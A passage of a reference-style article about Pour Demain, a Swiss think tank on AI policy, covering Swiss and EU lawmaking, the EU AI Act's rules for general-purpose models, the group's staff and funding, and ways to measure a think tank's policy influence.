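# Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank on AI policy

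## Pour Demain and how AI policy is made in Bern and Brussels

Pour Demain is a small nonprofit Swiss think tank that works on policy for artificial intelligence (AI). It researches public policy and tries to persuade governments to adopt its proposals, but has no formal power in Bern or Brussels. In Bern, where the Swiss government and parliament sit, it writes recommendations and brings officials and members of parliament together with researchers and companies. Its AI programme manager develops those recommendations in dialogue with science, politics, civil society and industry, according to his OECD profile, *David Marti*. In Brussels, the seat of the main EU institutions, it works through a European arm, Pour Demain Europe, and makes recommendations on the rules for general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

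### Bern

The seven ministers of the Federal Council govern Switzerland together as equals. The two chambers of parliament elect them in a joint sitting. The ministers come from four parties, and no party has a majority in the council or in parliament, according to the Federal Chancellery's guide to the country's institutions, *The Swiss Confederation* (2025). Supporters of a proposal therefore have to find a new majority each time.

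Most Swiss laws begin with the Federal Council. Fewer than one in five starts with an initiative from parliament or from a canton, one of the country's 26 member states. Under the *Government and Administration Organisation Act of 21 March 1997*, the Council directs the preparation of laws, submits the drafts to parliament and issues ordinances, the detailed rules that fill in a law. Ordinances pass without a vote in parliament, although a parliamentary committee can ask to see the draft of an important one. They can contain much of what a technical law requires in practice, so a group that follows only the parliamentary debate will miss part of the decision.

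Parliament consists of the National Council, whose 200 members represent the population, and the Council of States, whose 46 members represent the cantons. The chambers have equal powers and meet four times a year for three weeks. Nearly all members hold a job outside parliament, and parliament has hardly any staff, according to Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international service. Swissinfo also cites a 2017 study that estimated federal members' parliamentary work at a median of 50% of a full-time job, not counting campaigning and public engagements. Members receive 33,000 francs a year for staff and material costs combined, according to parliament's table of members' pay. That is not enough to pay one full-time assistant at ordinary Swiss wages. The Parliamentary Services, a shared staff, support the committees and run a library, but a member who wants to act on a subject as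 new and technical as AI still has few people in parliament to ask. An outside group can help by offering a short, usable text, as can the trade associations, companies and universities that compete with it for the member's attention.

Such a text usually takes the form of a motion or a postulate. A motion orders the Federal Council to present a bill or take a measure, and both chambers must agree to it. A postulate orders the Federal Council to examine whether a bill or measure is necessary and to report back, and needs the agreement of only one chamber. The Parlamentsdienste's *Faktenblatt Parlamentarische Vorstösse* (2025), a factsheet by the parliament's staff, describes the procedure. A member, a parliamentary group or a committee submits the text, which in the National Council may not exceed 2,400 characters including the reasons for it. The Federal Council recommends acceptance or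 rejection, normally by the start of the next session, and the chamber then votes. If it accepts a motion, the other chamber can accept, reject or amend it, and an amended motion returns to the first. If a chamber has not finished with a member's text two years after its submission, the text lapses.

Acceptance does not guarantee a result. If the Federal Council has not carried out a motion after two years, it must report every year on what it has done and still plans to do, and parliament may eventually drop the motion. The Federal Council can answer a postulate in a separate report, in its general report on motions and postulates, or in the explanatory paper for a bill, according to the Swiss Parliament's *Faktenblatt Postulat*. It may conclude that no new rule is necessary.

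In the National Council, a text goes on a list for the last day of the session if its author agrees with the Federal Council's recommendation. If the recommendation is to accept and no member objects, the chamber accepts the text without discussion. A single objection postpones it to a later session, where it may run out of time. Acceptance by this route shows only that the government was willing and no member objected, which is much less than a majority won in debate. A small group can therefore do well by talking beforehand to the member who signs the text and the officials who draft the government's recommendation. Neither conversation has to be on the public record. Curia Vista, the online database of parliamentary business, lists a text's author and co-signatories and the Federal Council's response, but has no entry for an outside organisation that suggested the idea.

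Before the Federal Council decides whether to legislate, it often asks its own offices for an expert report. For AI, the main example is the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation*, dated 12 February 2025. On the same day, the Federal Council decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and adapt Swiss law to it. These reports narrow the options before parliament votes, and outside groups have no fixed role in writing them. They have to wait for officials to ask, or arrange a meeting themselves. Pour Demain arranged one in the summer of 2022, when it held a workshop on AI during the parliamentary session with Reatch, a Swiss think tank for science. National Council members, civil servants, researchers and business representatives took part, according to the resulting white paper, Reatch's *Monitoring artificial intelligence*.

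Outside groups get a formal chance to comment later, during the consultation. The Federal Council, or sometimes a parliamentary committee, sends out a preliminary draft of the law for comment. It then writes the final draft, which goes to parliament with a dispatch, a report that explains the law in detail. *How do you make a law*, on the official portal ch.ch, lists parties, interest groups and non-governmental organisations among those who comment. Under Article 4 of the *Federal Act of 18 March 2005 on the Consultation Procedure*, any person or organisation may submit an opinion, invited or not. Officials must invite certain bodies, including the cantonal governments, the parties in parliament and the national umbrella organisations of business.

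An uninvited opinion may carry less weight. Under Article 2 of the same Act, the consultation should tell the government whether a project is accurate in substance, whether the authorities can carry it out and whether the public will accept it. A think tank with a few specialists can help with the first two questions, but it has little to offer on public acceptance compared with a canton that will have to apply the law or a party that can campaign against it. Once both chambers have passed a law, 50,000 voters or eight cantons can also force a popular vote on it. An association able to collect that many signatures can therefore credibly threaten a referendum while the text can still be changed, which a small think tank normally cannot do.

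Passing a Swiss law can take anywhere from 12 months to more than ten years, according to a Federal Chancellery estimate in Swissinfo's *How many steps does it take to pass a Swiss law?* An idea that a group proposes to a member of parliament may therefore appear in a bill long after that member has left and several other groups have made similar proposals.

### Brussels

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The European Parliament, elected by the citizens of the 27 member states, and the Council of the EU, where ministers of the national governments sit, then amend the proposal and have to agree on a single text. (The Council of the EU is separate from the Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation in Strasbourg to which Switzerland does belong.) After adoption, the Commission and national authorities apply the law. Outside groups can approach people in all of these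 institutions. Much of the Parliament's detailed work happens in committees. Jimmy Farrell, who co-leads Pour Demain's EU work, dealt with the AI Act in the secretariat of the committee on the internal market and consumer protection, according to his Tech Policy Press profile, *Jimmy Farrell*.

The AI Act is the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The Commission's Q&A *Scope and objectives* lists the Act's purposes as reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and protecting democracy, the rule of law and the environment. For most AI systems, the duties depend on the use. The Act bans a few practices and places heavy duties on high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants. It requires transparency for some other uses, so that people talking to a chatbot, for instance, know they are dealing with a machine, and leaves the rest largely alone.

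General-purpose AI models stand outside this ladder, because a model with hundreds of uses cannot be ranked by its use. The Act defines them as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other developers can build into many different products. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* gives one reason for regulating the models themselves, which is that a range of other AI systems, in Europe and elsewhere, are built on them. Article 53 requires every provider of such a model to document it, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

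Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Systemic risk means that the most capable general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that this harm can spread through all the products built on them.

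The legislators used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in for capability when deciding which models fall in this group. The law presumes that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach this threshold in less than twelve days. A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model does not pose such risks, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold. These corrections are necessary because computation is a rough guide to capability, and better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. Computation is still convenient for a regulator because a developer can estimate it before training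 starts.

The Act gives no corresponding figure for when a model begins to count as general-purpose. The Commission supplied one in guidelines in July 2025, using 10^23 operations together with the ability to generate language, according to its notice, which PubAffairs Bruxelles republished as *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. This figure is a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. Companies therefore need guidelines that officials wrote a year after the Act became law to know whether it applies to their models.

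Much else in the Act works this way. The articles oblige a provider to assess systemic risk without specifying which tests it should run, how often or with what safety margin. The Commission wanted a law that would not become outdated as technology changed, and most of the expertise needed to write detailed criteria lay outside the legislature. The Commission therefore asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for technical standards, which were expected to take up to three years. Rules for general-purpose models were needed sooner, so the legislators provided for a code of practice that providers can use in the meantime. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool, written by independent experts, with which providers can show that they meet Articles 53 and 55. The documents came out in the last month before the duties began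 on 2 August 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2025) dates the code to 10 July, the guidelines to 18 July and the template for summaries of training data to 24 July.

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models and can demand documents from them and evaluate their models. It also organised the drafting of the code and chairs the taskforce of the code's signatories.

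*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024), an early analysis, argued that the Act moves AI governance from reacting to problems towards anticipating them, but left open whether the authorities can enforce it, whether it will stay up to date and how democratically legitimate it is. Legitimacy is a particular difficulty for the later documents, because no elected chamber votes on them line by line. This also gives a small group with technical knowledge an opportunity, since it can improve a paragraph on model testing without a parliamentary majority if a drafter finds its comment useful. The companies that will have to follow the paragraph have the same opportunity, and they can afford many more people to write comments.

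### Why a Swiss group works in Brussels

Switzerland is not a member of the EU, so it has no vote in the Council of the EU and elects no members of the European Parliament. It is also outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to three neighbouring countries. Swiss voters rejected EEA membership in 1992. More than 100 bilateral agreements govern Switzerland's relations with the EU, its most important trading partner.

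The AI Act can still apply to Swiss companies. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *What to take away from the European law on artificial intelligence* explains that the Act covers providers based anywhere if their AI system is put on the EU market or its output is used in the EU. A Zurich firm that sells recruitment software to a German employer has to meet the same requirements as a competitor in Munich. The firm can take part in a consultation in Bern on any Swiss AI law, and its canton can help force a referendum, but neither can change the EU law. A Swiss organisation that wants to influence the EU rules has to make its case in Brussels as an outsider, with evidence and drafting suggestions.

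EU rules may also affect people in Switzerland who never deal with an EU company. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to shape rules worldwide through the size of its market. Firms that must adapt to EU law often find it cheaper to apply the same standard everywhere. The effect seems likely for general-purpose models, since a provider that tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it in France has also tested the model that Swiss customers will use. It is weaker where a company can postpone a release in the EU or sell a different version there. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) finds both new challenges and new opportunities for this influence. The direct case for a Swiss presence in Brussels is that Swiss firms selling into the EU must comply with its rules, whether or not the effect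 holds for AI.

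## Founding, staff, funding and agenda

Pour Demain had an office in Brussels by September 2024, weeks after the AI Act entered into force, though the office may have opened earlier. Its job advertisement *Operations Lead*, with a deadline of 15 September 2024, listed Berlin, Brussels and Bern as possible work locations.

Much of the evidence on how the organisation works comes from five job advertisements it published between 2024 and 2026. They are good evidence of its offices, posts and plans, because a new employee would soon notice a mistake, but weaker evidence of its results, because an employer wants to impress applicants.

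### Founding and structure

The earliest activity found for Pour Demain is a workshop it held with Reatch in the summer of 2022. A search did not find its founding year, the names of its founders, board members or funders, its seat or legal form in Switzerland, its budget, or an entry in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of organisations that try to influence its institutions. Some of this information may still be public, for instance in annual reports.

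Who could change Pour Demain's course depends on its legal form, which is missing here. Swiss nonprofits are usually associations or foundations. An association can exist without an entry in the commercial register, and its members elect the board and can replace it. A foundation has no members. It must register, a public authority supervises it, and its money is tied to the purpose its founder wrote down.

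By early 2026 Pour Demain consisted of three legal entities, in Switzerland, Belgium and Germany, according to its job advertisement *Operations Specialist*. The advertisement, which had a deadline of 15 March 2026, sought someone to handle compliance, bookkeeping and grants across all three. An operations lead and an executive lead ran the organisation day to day. Groups of this kind often have separate entities because a local body can employ people under local law and apply for funding open only to domestic organisations. Separate entities also make the group harder to follow from outside, since each falls under its own country's rules on accounts and disclosure.

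Pour Demain Europe was still becoming a separate organisation in August 2026, when Pour Demain was looking for a managing director for it. The director was to represent the European arm in talks with "the Pour Demain Board, funders, and partners" while it built up its own leadership, which suggests that the parent's board still had final authority.

Despite its name, Pour Demain Europe seems by then to have run Pour Demain's AI work in Switzerland as well as Brussels. In the same advertisement, Pour Demain listed contacts with the Swiss parliament and federal administration among the European arm's results, and it planned a team "across Brussels and Switzerland". The advertisement does not mention Pour Demain's work on development aid.

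### Staff

Pour Demain Europe had five staff in August 2026 and wanted to grow to more than ten. In March, the whole organisation was planning to grow to 15 or more. These are headcounts, and several advertised posts were part-time, so the full-time equivalent is probably lower.

David Marti, who has led Pour Demain's AI policy work, came to the role with a background in physics, data science and technology policy. He had worked for the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment and a renewable energy company, so he already knew the federal administration and energy, one of the two industries that Pour Demain later studied. His author page at the Swiss legal publisher Weblaw includes an article from July 2024, so he was in the post until at least around then.

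Jimmy Farrell, who worked at the European Parliament before Pour Demain, holds a bachelor's degree in economics and a master's in public policy from Erasmus University Rotterdam. He has also worked in EU public affairs consultancy, close to industry, on digital and financial technology. His background is useful for a group with little money, because someone who has worked in a committee secretariat knows when a text can still be changed and who is drafting it.

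Farrell's OECD profile lists him as EU AI policy lead, and his Tech Policy Press profile lists him as co-lead. Neither profile is dated, but Pour Demain probably published *Advocate for safe Artificial Intelligence in the EU* between the two. This advertisement, from the autumn of 2024, sought a co-lead to work alongside the existing lead from January 2025. Farrell may therefore have been the only person in charge of the Brussels team's EU work until the end of 2024, when the drafting of the code of practice was already under way. By August 2026 Pour Demain had a director of AI policy, whom its advertisements do not name. Whether Farrell and Marti still work there is unconfirmed.

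Four other names appear on Pour Demain's publications. Marti wrote about monitoring AI with Luca Schaufelberger in 2022, and co-wrote the 2023 study of AI in critical infrastructure with Tobias Häberli, Nicolas Zahn and Patrick Stadler. The publications alone do not show whether these four were employees, freelancers or partners from other organisations.

Neither Marti nor Farrell comes from a laboratory that builds or tests large AI models. That is normal for a policy group, but it became more of a handicap as the questions became more technical. Pour Demain seems to have recognised this. *(Senior) Advisor, AI Safety*, another of its job advertisements from August 2026, offered two tracks. Policy staff would live in Brussels and meet officials of the AI Office, the Commission and Parliament. Research staff would work on testing methods, standards and incident reporting, and could live elsewhere.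 Hands-on experience with testing models was desirable but not essential for the research track.

Marti and Farrell also sit, or have sat, on expert groups of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares policies and issues recommendations. Marti's is the Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability. Farrell's is the Expert Group on AI Incidents, whose subject is close to one of Pour Demain's main subjects in the EU, the duty to report serious incidents. Switzerland belongs to the OECD, so a Swiss organisation is not an outsider there. The groups cannot make law, but members gain regular contact with specialists and officials from many countries, and some standing with officials who have never heard of Pour Demain.

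The OECD lists Farrell under "Civil society" and Marti under "Business", although they worked for the same nonprofit. The "Business" label is probably a slip or a loose category, and it is not evidence of corporate funding.

### From monitoring AI in Switzerland to frontier models

Pour Demain's first documented AI work concerned Switzerland. In 2022 it proposed that the country monitor AI, and in 2023 it studied AI in energy and health care. *Navigating the AI Landscape in Switzerland* reports that Pour Demain interviewed experts from 38 Swiss organisations for that study. Marti's July 2024 article dealt with the Council of Europe convention. Up to this point, the main question was how a small country should handle AI that others had built and its own hospitals and power companies would use.

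By the autumn of 2024 Pour Demain's emphasis had changed. Its co-lead for EU policy was to work on enforcement of the AI Act and on the technical standards that CEN and CENELEC were writing. It now described itself as a European think tank, though Marti's OECD profile describes it as Swiss. By August 2026 its focus had moved from the organisations that use AI to the few companies that build the most powerful systems, and it was using the term "frontier AI" for the most capable models at any given time. Its listed subjects included enforcement of the code of practice and "glass-box" evaluation, in which outside testers see more than a model's answers, unlike in black-box testing.

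Pour Demain continued its Swiss work while its EU work grew and overtook it. It was preparing for the AI summit due in Switzerland in 2027 and wanted the new managing director to help position the organisation for the summit.

Pour Demain has worked on subjects other than AI since at least 2024. In September of that year its three subjects were AI safety, biosecurity and international cooperation. Biosecurity means protection against dangerous biological agents, whether they spread naturally, escape from a laboratory or serve as weapons. Two months later Pour Demain described its key areas as AI "and, separately, biosecurity". In 2025 it and RAND Europe, a far larger research institute, were among the five organisations behind the Centre for Future Generations' *Priorities to uphold European biosecurity in 2025*, a briefing that urged the EU to strengthen biosecurity alongside its push for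 biotechnology.

By March 2026 Pour Demain had dropped biosecurity from its description. Its two subjects were now AI and "high-impact global development cooperation", which it said helped to "redirect millions", presumably from other people's aid budgets, towards the most cost-effective programmes in global health and poverty relief. The development work is probably less new than it looks, because the 2024 list already included "international cooperation", the Swiss government's usual term for development aid.

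It is unclear why biosecurity disappeared. Pour Demain may have lost the person who knew the subject, reached the end of a grant, or decided that it could do more good elsewhere. It may also have continued some biosecurity work but not mentioned it in an advertisement for an operations post.

### Money

Pour Demain is funded at least partly by grants. In March 2026 it sought an operations specialist to track spending against grant conditions set by "major institutional funders" and help write applications and reports, preferably with experience of reporting to philanthropic funders. The application form also mentioned "room for funding calculations", which in charity evaluation are estimates of how much more money an organisation could use well. Donors who ask for this figure tend to compare charities before giving.

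Pour Demain's budget can only be guessed from the size of its staff. If one post costs about €100,000 a year, including social contributions and a share of the rent, the five people at Pour Demain Europe cost about €500,000 a year, and ten would cost €1 million. The true figure could easily be a third higher or lower. The plan to double the team in 2026 means that Pour Demain either had new money or expected it. It was also willing to exceed its usual pay scale for the managing director.

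The EU Transparency Register is the obvious place to look for better figures. It covers organisations that try to influence EU policy, and is meant to let the public see which interests they represent, on whose behalf, and with what resources, including donations. According to the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, the current rules rest on an agreement between Parliament, the Council and the Commission that took effect on 1 July 2021. Pour Demain's work in Brussels is the kind the register covers. Its 2024 job advertisement asked for someone who enjoys "daily interactions with politicians and EU officials".

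Even a complete entry would leave gaps. Organisations that register as non-commercial have not had to declare a lobbying budget since 20 September 2021, according to *Positive Money Europe*, a page on LobbyFacts, which republishes the register's data. The page covers a campaign group for monetary reform. It lists the number of people who lobby, how much of their time they spend on it, how many have passes to the European Parliament, and how many high-level meetings they have had at the Commission, but it gives no lobbying costs. For a nonprofit, the register is therefore a better guide to lobbying staff and access than to spending.

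### Donors and independence

A think tank's funding matters because its comments carry weight when they appear to come from people with nothing to gain. When an association of chemical companies comments on a draft law, officials know whose interest it serves and can discount the comment accordingly. If a think tank's donor has something to gain, officials discount its comment too little. This concern prompts recurring inquiries, including one into Brussels think tanks in 2025 by Follow the Money, an investigative newsroom.

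Donors can influence a think tank without dictating what it writes. The simplest way is to pick an organisation that already agrees with them and help it grow. Its staff still write exactly what they believe, but they now have ten people in Brussels to promote those beliefs, while another set of equally honest beliefs has nobody there to promote it. Donors can also fund particular projects and not others, which shapes the agenda more than the conclusions. Staff who know that a grant is up for renewal may also avoid a subject without anyone asking them to.

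Think tanks answer that the way they raise money protects their independence. Avenir Suisse, a Swiss think tank that promotes free-market ideas, is a clear example. Its *About Us* attributes its independence to long-term donors and corporate governance rules. Its *Annual Report 2025* also cites a broad base of support, with 124 companies and private individuals contributing that year, and reports that 33 existing donors renewed their commitment.

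Both points have some force. A donor who has promised several years of money cannot threaten to withdraw it next month, and one donor of 124 can leave without doing much damage. But neither addresses the worry about selection. Companies may well support a free-market think tank because they share an interest in free-market policies, and a hundred donors who want the same thing do little to limit each other's influence.

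Most of the facts needed to judge how much of this applies to Pour Demain are missing. It calls itself independent and nonprofit. Its reference to major institutional funders sounds like a few large grants rather than many small ones. If so, having a broad range of funders would be a weak defence of its independence. On the rough figures above, a single donor giving €200,000 a year would pay for two of the five people at Pour Demain Europe. Multi-year grants would make that less worrying, but the length of its grants is unknown.

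The kind of donor matters as much as the number. If an AI developer paid for Pour Demain's work on the code of practice, that would be a serious conflict of interest, and nothing in the advertisements points to it. Pour Demain's positions would also be a strange thing for a developer to buy. It wants outsiders to have deeper access to the models and the AI Office to have more staff, and both of these make life harder for the companies under supervision. (The argument is not watertight, since a large company can live with rules that a smaller rival finds expensive.)

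Philanthropic money is the likelier source, and it raises a different concern. A foundation that fears catastrophic AI accidents has no product to protect, but it will look for groups that share its view. Pour Demain's move from hospitals and power grids to frontier models would be expected if such donors had become more important to it, or if its staff had simply followed the AI Act and the progress of the technology, as many people in the field did in those years. A list of grants with dates and purposes would help to separate the two explanations by showing whether the money came before or after the change of subject.

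## How to tell whether a think tank has changed a policy

A think tank that depends on grants has to tell its donors what it achieved, and such accounts easily confuse four things. Output is the paper it published or the workshop it held. Access means it put its case to someone involved in the decision, such as a member of parliament or the official drafting a text. Uptake means its idea, or something close to it, appeared in a law, a report or a guideline. Influence means the decision would have been different without the think tank.

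Uptake, meaning that a think tank's proposal appears in the final policy, is what people most often mistake for influence. An official may have drafted the idea before the think tank proposed it, or several other groups may have proposed it too. A think tank can also have influence without uptake, for example by persuading a drafter to drop a harmful clause, which leaves no trace in the final text.

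Andreas Dür, a political scientist who uses the word in this causal sense, describes three obstacles to measuring influence in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008). Groups act through several channels, including talking directly with officials, campaigning publicly and helping to choose who decides. They also lobby against each other, so a group that seems to have lost may have prevented something worse. Groups can act at different stages too. A group that shaped a proposal before the European Commission published it has no need to lobby afterwards, so anyone who studies only the later debate will conclude that it did nothing.

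### Asking, tracing and comparing

The easiest method is to survey the groups themselves, their rivals or expert observers about who had influence. This can capture every channel of influence at once, but it measures reputation, and the people who answer have their own interests. An association may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Dür notes that on EU trade policy, non-governmental organisations complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the non-governmental organisations. Experts may just repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful.

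Process-tracing follows a decision from what a group wanted, through its attempts to reach the decision-makers and their responses, to the outcome. Maria Green Cowles used it in 1995 to argue that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of business leaders, had helped to bring about the Single European Act, the treaty that prepared the single market. Her evidence was that the Round Table had access to key decision-makers, that their decisions contained its ideas, and that the timing matched. Such evidence is persuasive when all the parts fit, but the ideas and timing would be the same if the Round Table had joined a movement already under way.

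Tracing can miss important steps because they happen in private. If nobody recorded a phone call, a strict researcher finds a gap in the chain and may conclude that the group had no effect. Researchers also have no agreed measure of influence. One case study looked at an oil companies' forum that opposed an EU compensation fund for oil pollution. The EU did not set up the fund, but the study still rated the forum as not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür disagrees, since the forum got what it wanted. His view seems better for a group like Pour Demain, whose requests are often about technical matters such as how to test a model.

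The remaining method compares what a group asked for with what it got. Researchers can apply it to many decisions, and it can detect secret influence, because the result should still be visible in the text. But it can overstate influence, because it counts matches that had other causes. Simple counting can also make a group that wins two requests out of ten look weak, when those two may be the only ones it cared about.

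Paired comparison, one version of this method, gives each group a score even for a single decision. The researcher takes every pair of groups and awards a point to the one whose position was closer to the final decision, or half a point each for a tie, then ranks the groups by total points. With n groups there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 groups require 190 comparisons. A group that asks for far more than it expects will score badly, even if its demand moved the decision a long way in its direction.

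Dür expects tracing to underestimate influence and comparison to overestimate it, so he recommends combining them. He has no general rule for when they disagree. For a think tank with a thin public record, a practical approach is to treat the matches found by comparison as an upper limit on its influence and the steps that can be traced as a lower limit.

### Lobbying in camps

The largest studies of EU lobbying compare the positions interest groups take with the final policy to identify winners and losers. Klüver proposed the basic technique in *Measuring Interest Group Influence Using Quantitative Text Analysis* (2009). *The contextual nature of lobbying* (Klüver, 2011) applied it to 2,696 interest groups and 56 policy issues, using a computer analysis of the texts in Commission consultations. Software for this kind of analysis typically counts words and places texts with similar vocabulary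 close together on a scale.

Klüver's *Lobbying as a collective enterprise* (2013) found that lobbying success depended on the relative size of the coalition on each side and on how much attention the issue attracted. The characteristics of individual groups had no systematic effect. Klüver's explanation is that whole camps, not single groups, supply the information, citizen support and economic power that decide the result.

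A small group can win if it has the right allies, but relying on them makes it much harder to give the group credit, because its allies might have won without it. Word counts are also a crude way to measure the group's influence, because adding one sentence on incident reporting to a long document hardly changes the document's vocabulary.

By contrast, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) found in *Interest group success in the European Union* that business did worse than citizen groups, especially where conflict was high and the European Parliament had more power. They collected the positions of 1,043 groups, companies and other non-state actors on 112 contested issues in 70 legislative proposals that the Commission made between 2008 and 2010. They attribute the result to the Commission usually wanting new regulation, which citizen groups support, while business defends the existing rules.

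The paper calls this success rather than influence because some of the winners may just have been lucky, although it adds that luck alone should not favour one type of group so consistently. The same caution applies to any organisation that favours stricter AI rules. If the Commission already wants such rules, the organisation's requests will tend to match the outcome even if no official has read them.

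### An invented example

Suppose a small think tank sends ten requests to the officials drafting an AI guideline, and the final text meets six of them. The think tank then reports a success rate of 60%.

| What happened to the request | Number | Possible credit to the think tank |
|---|---|---|
| It was already in the first draft | 3 | None, unless the think tank had reached the drafters earlier |
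| The drafters added it later, and larger groups had also asked for it | 2 | A share at most |
| The drafters added it later, and no other group is known to have asked | 1 | Full credit is possible |
| It is not in the final text | 4 | None for uptake |

The think tank alone can therefore be credited with at most one of the six successes, and possibly none. The drafters may have thought of the sixth point themselves, or a company may have suggested it in a private meeting. An email from a drafter would help to show where the point came from, as would a distinctive phrase in the drafters' text that otherwise appears only in the think tank's paper.

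The count can also understate what the think tank achieved, in ways the 60% figure doesn't capture. If a large company had tried to delete the three points in the first draft, the think tank's support may have helped to keep them. And if the sixth point was the one the think tank cared about most, one success out of ten could be an excellent result for a few weeks of work.

### Pour Demain's declared meetings

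Access is easier to check than influence, at least in Brussels. Members of the European Parliament have to publish their meetings with lobbyists. *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno 2026), an analysis for the campaign group Transparency International EU, reports that since December 2024 more than 1,400 Commission officials have been allowed to meet only registered lobbyists and have had to publish the meetings and minutes. *Think tanks in Brussels* (Blum 2026), a French government study, suggests that contact with decision-makers may be a more measurable indicator of a think tank's influence. Such contact can be measured, but it shows access rather than influence.

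A search found one declared meeting for Pour Demain, with Axel Voss, a German centre-right member of the European Parliament, and none with the European Commission. The meeting, on 1 September 2025, was about copyright and generative AI, and its entry lists Pour Demain Europe among about 140 names. The entry comes from MP of the Week's *Axel Voss* (2026), which republishes Parliament's data, and has not been confirmed in Parliament's own meetings search.

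The other names include Google, Meta, Anthropic, Netflix, the Premier League and the chemical company BASF. With that many participants, it must have been a large briefing or hearing. If it lasted two hours and everyone spoke, each would have had less than a minute. Copyright also does not seem to be one of Pour Demain's main subjects, so it may have attended mostly to listen.

Voss was the rapporteur, the member responsible for drafting the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, which a committee adopted on 28 January 2026. In the annex, he names the lobbyists whose input he included, and Pour Demain is not among them. This is only weak evidence that Pour Demain had no influence. Voss (2025) had already attached a nearly identical list to his draft in June, so he probably compiled most of it before the September meeting. The final list also repeats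 a run of names, which suggests he did not update it carefully.

One entry in two years would be a poor result for an organisation whose 2024 job advertisement promised daily contact with politicians and officials. Either the advertisement exaggerated or, quite possibly, most of the contact left no entry. Kergueno found that only slightly more than half of the members consistently log organisations under their official register names, so a search by name can miss meetings. The European Parliament gives a similar warning on the search page for its own managers' meetings. Before December 2024, the Commission published only the meetings of commissioners, their personal staff and the heads of its departments, so a conversation with a junior official who was drafting a text would not have appeared.

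It is also normal for an organisation to have no declared meetings with the Commission. Kergueno counted 27,523 declared meetings between December 2024 and April 2026, and 500 organisations accounted for 47% of them. The other 16,800 or so organisations in the register had fewer than 15,000, an average of less than one each. The same test is hardly possible in Bern, where such conversations need not go on record.

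### Money and staff

The Future Society, a Boston-based nonprofit that works on AI governance, shows how much access a modest organisation can get to policymakers. Its total budget in 2023 was €1,990,992, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024). Five donors provided about 96% of that budget. Four people worked part-time on EU policy, equal to two full-time posts. Between October 2023 and June 2024, they had five declared meetings about the AI Act with commissioners' personal staff.

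Two organisations closer to Pour Demain have received large grants from Open Philanthropy, a US funder with a programme on risks from advanced AI. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank that works on international cooperation over frontier AI, was recommended for $1,461,194 over two years, according to Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank, received €390,528 for reports on AI talent and the chip supply chain (Open Philanthropy, *Stiftung Neue Verantwortung*, 2022).

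Pour Demain Europe has five staff and a budget of, at a rough guess, €500,000 a year. It is probably smaller than the first two and is far smaller than the established Brussels think tanks. Blum gives annual budgets of €7.8 million for Bruegel, which specialises in economics, €6.2 million for the Centre for European Policy Studies and €5.7 million for the European Policy Centre. Google alone gives about €1 million a year to the twenty or so think tanks in Blum's sample.

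Technology companies spend €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, Blum reports, about 300 times the estimate for Pour Demain Europe. The ratio understates the gap in lobbying spending, because the companies' figure covers only lobbying, while the estimate for Pour Demain Europe covers all its costs. Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists*, a database run by Transparency International EU, warns that comparing these two kinds of figures directly is misleading.

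Money does not predict success as well as these figures might suggest. Klüver's results suggest that the size of the camp matters, and Dür cites a US study of 98 issues in which a group's financial resources only weakly predicted whether it got its way. Money does pay for staff to read each draft, respond before the deadline and attend the next meeting, whereas a team of five has to choose which drafts to skip.

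### Four questions for each case

Four questions can be put to each piece of Pour Demain's work:

- **What did Pour Demain want, and when did it ask?** The date matters because a request cannot explain a text that already existed.
- **Whom did it reach?** An official with a hand in the draft counts for more than a large audience.
- **What happened next?** The answer has to include the requests that failed as well as those that succeeded.
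- **What ties the outcome to Pour Demain?** Good evidence would be a drafter's acknowledgement, wording found in no other submission, or a change between two drafts that followed a documented contact. Pour Demain's own account is a reason to look for such evidence, and cannot replace it.

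## The 2022 proposal to monitor AI in Switzerland

In 2022 Pour Demain proposed that the Swiss government monitor which AI systems were in use in the country, what they could do and what harm they might cause. A motion in parliament contained much the same proposal in partly identical words, which makes this proposal easier to trace than most.

The idea grew out of the workshop that Pour Demain held during parliament's summer session with Reatch's Franxini Project, which brings scientists and politicians together. The participants discussed when Switzerland would need to monitor AI and who should do it. The white paper that followed does not list the participants, so it is unclear whether they included officials with a say over AI policy or a budget for it.

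David Marti and Luca Schaufelberger, who co-headed the Franxini Project, were the proposal's lead authors. Reatch's English version describes Pour Demain as a non-profit association, so Pour Demain was not a foundation then. At the time, it listed its subjects as pandemics, climate change and new technologies, so its later work on biosecurity probably came from an earlier interest.

### What monitoring meant

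Marti and Schaufelberger gave the monitoring four goals. It should find areas where AI could do good but few people use it, and identify what holds them back. It should detect safety risks in systems in use or about to be introduced, including threats to privacy and equal treatment. It should show people where machines make everyday decisions about them. And it should give parliament and the public current facts for weighing the advantages and disadvantages of AI.

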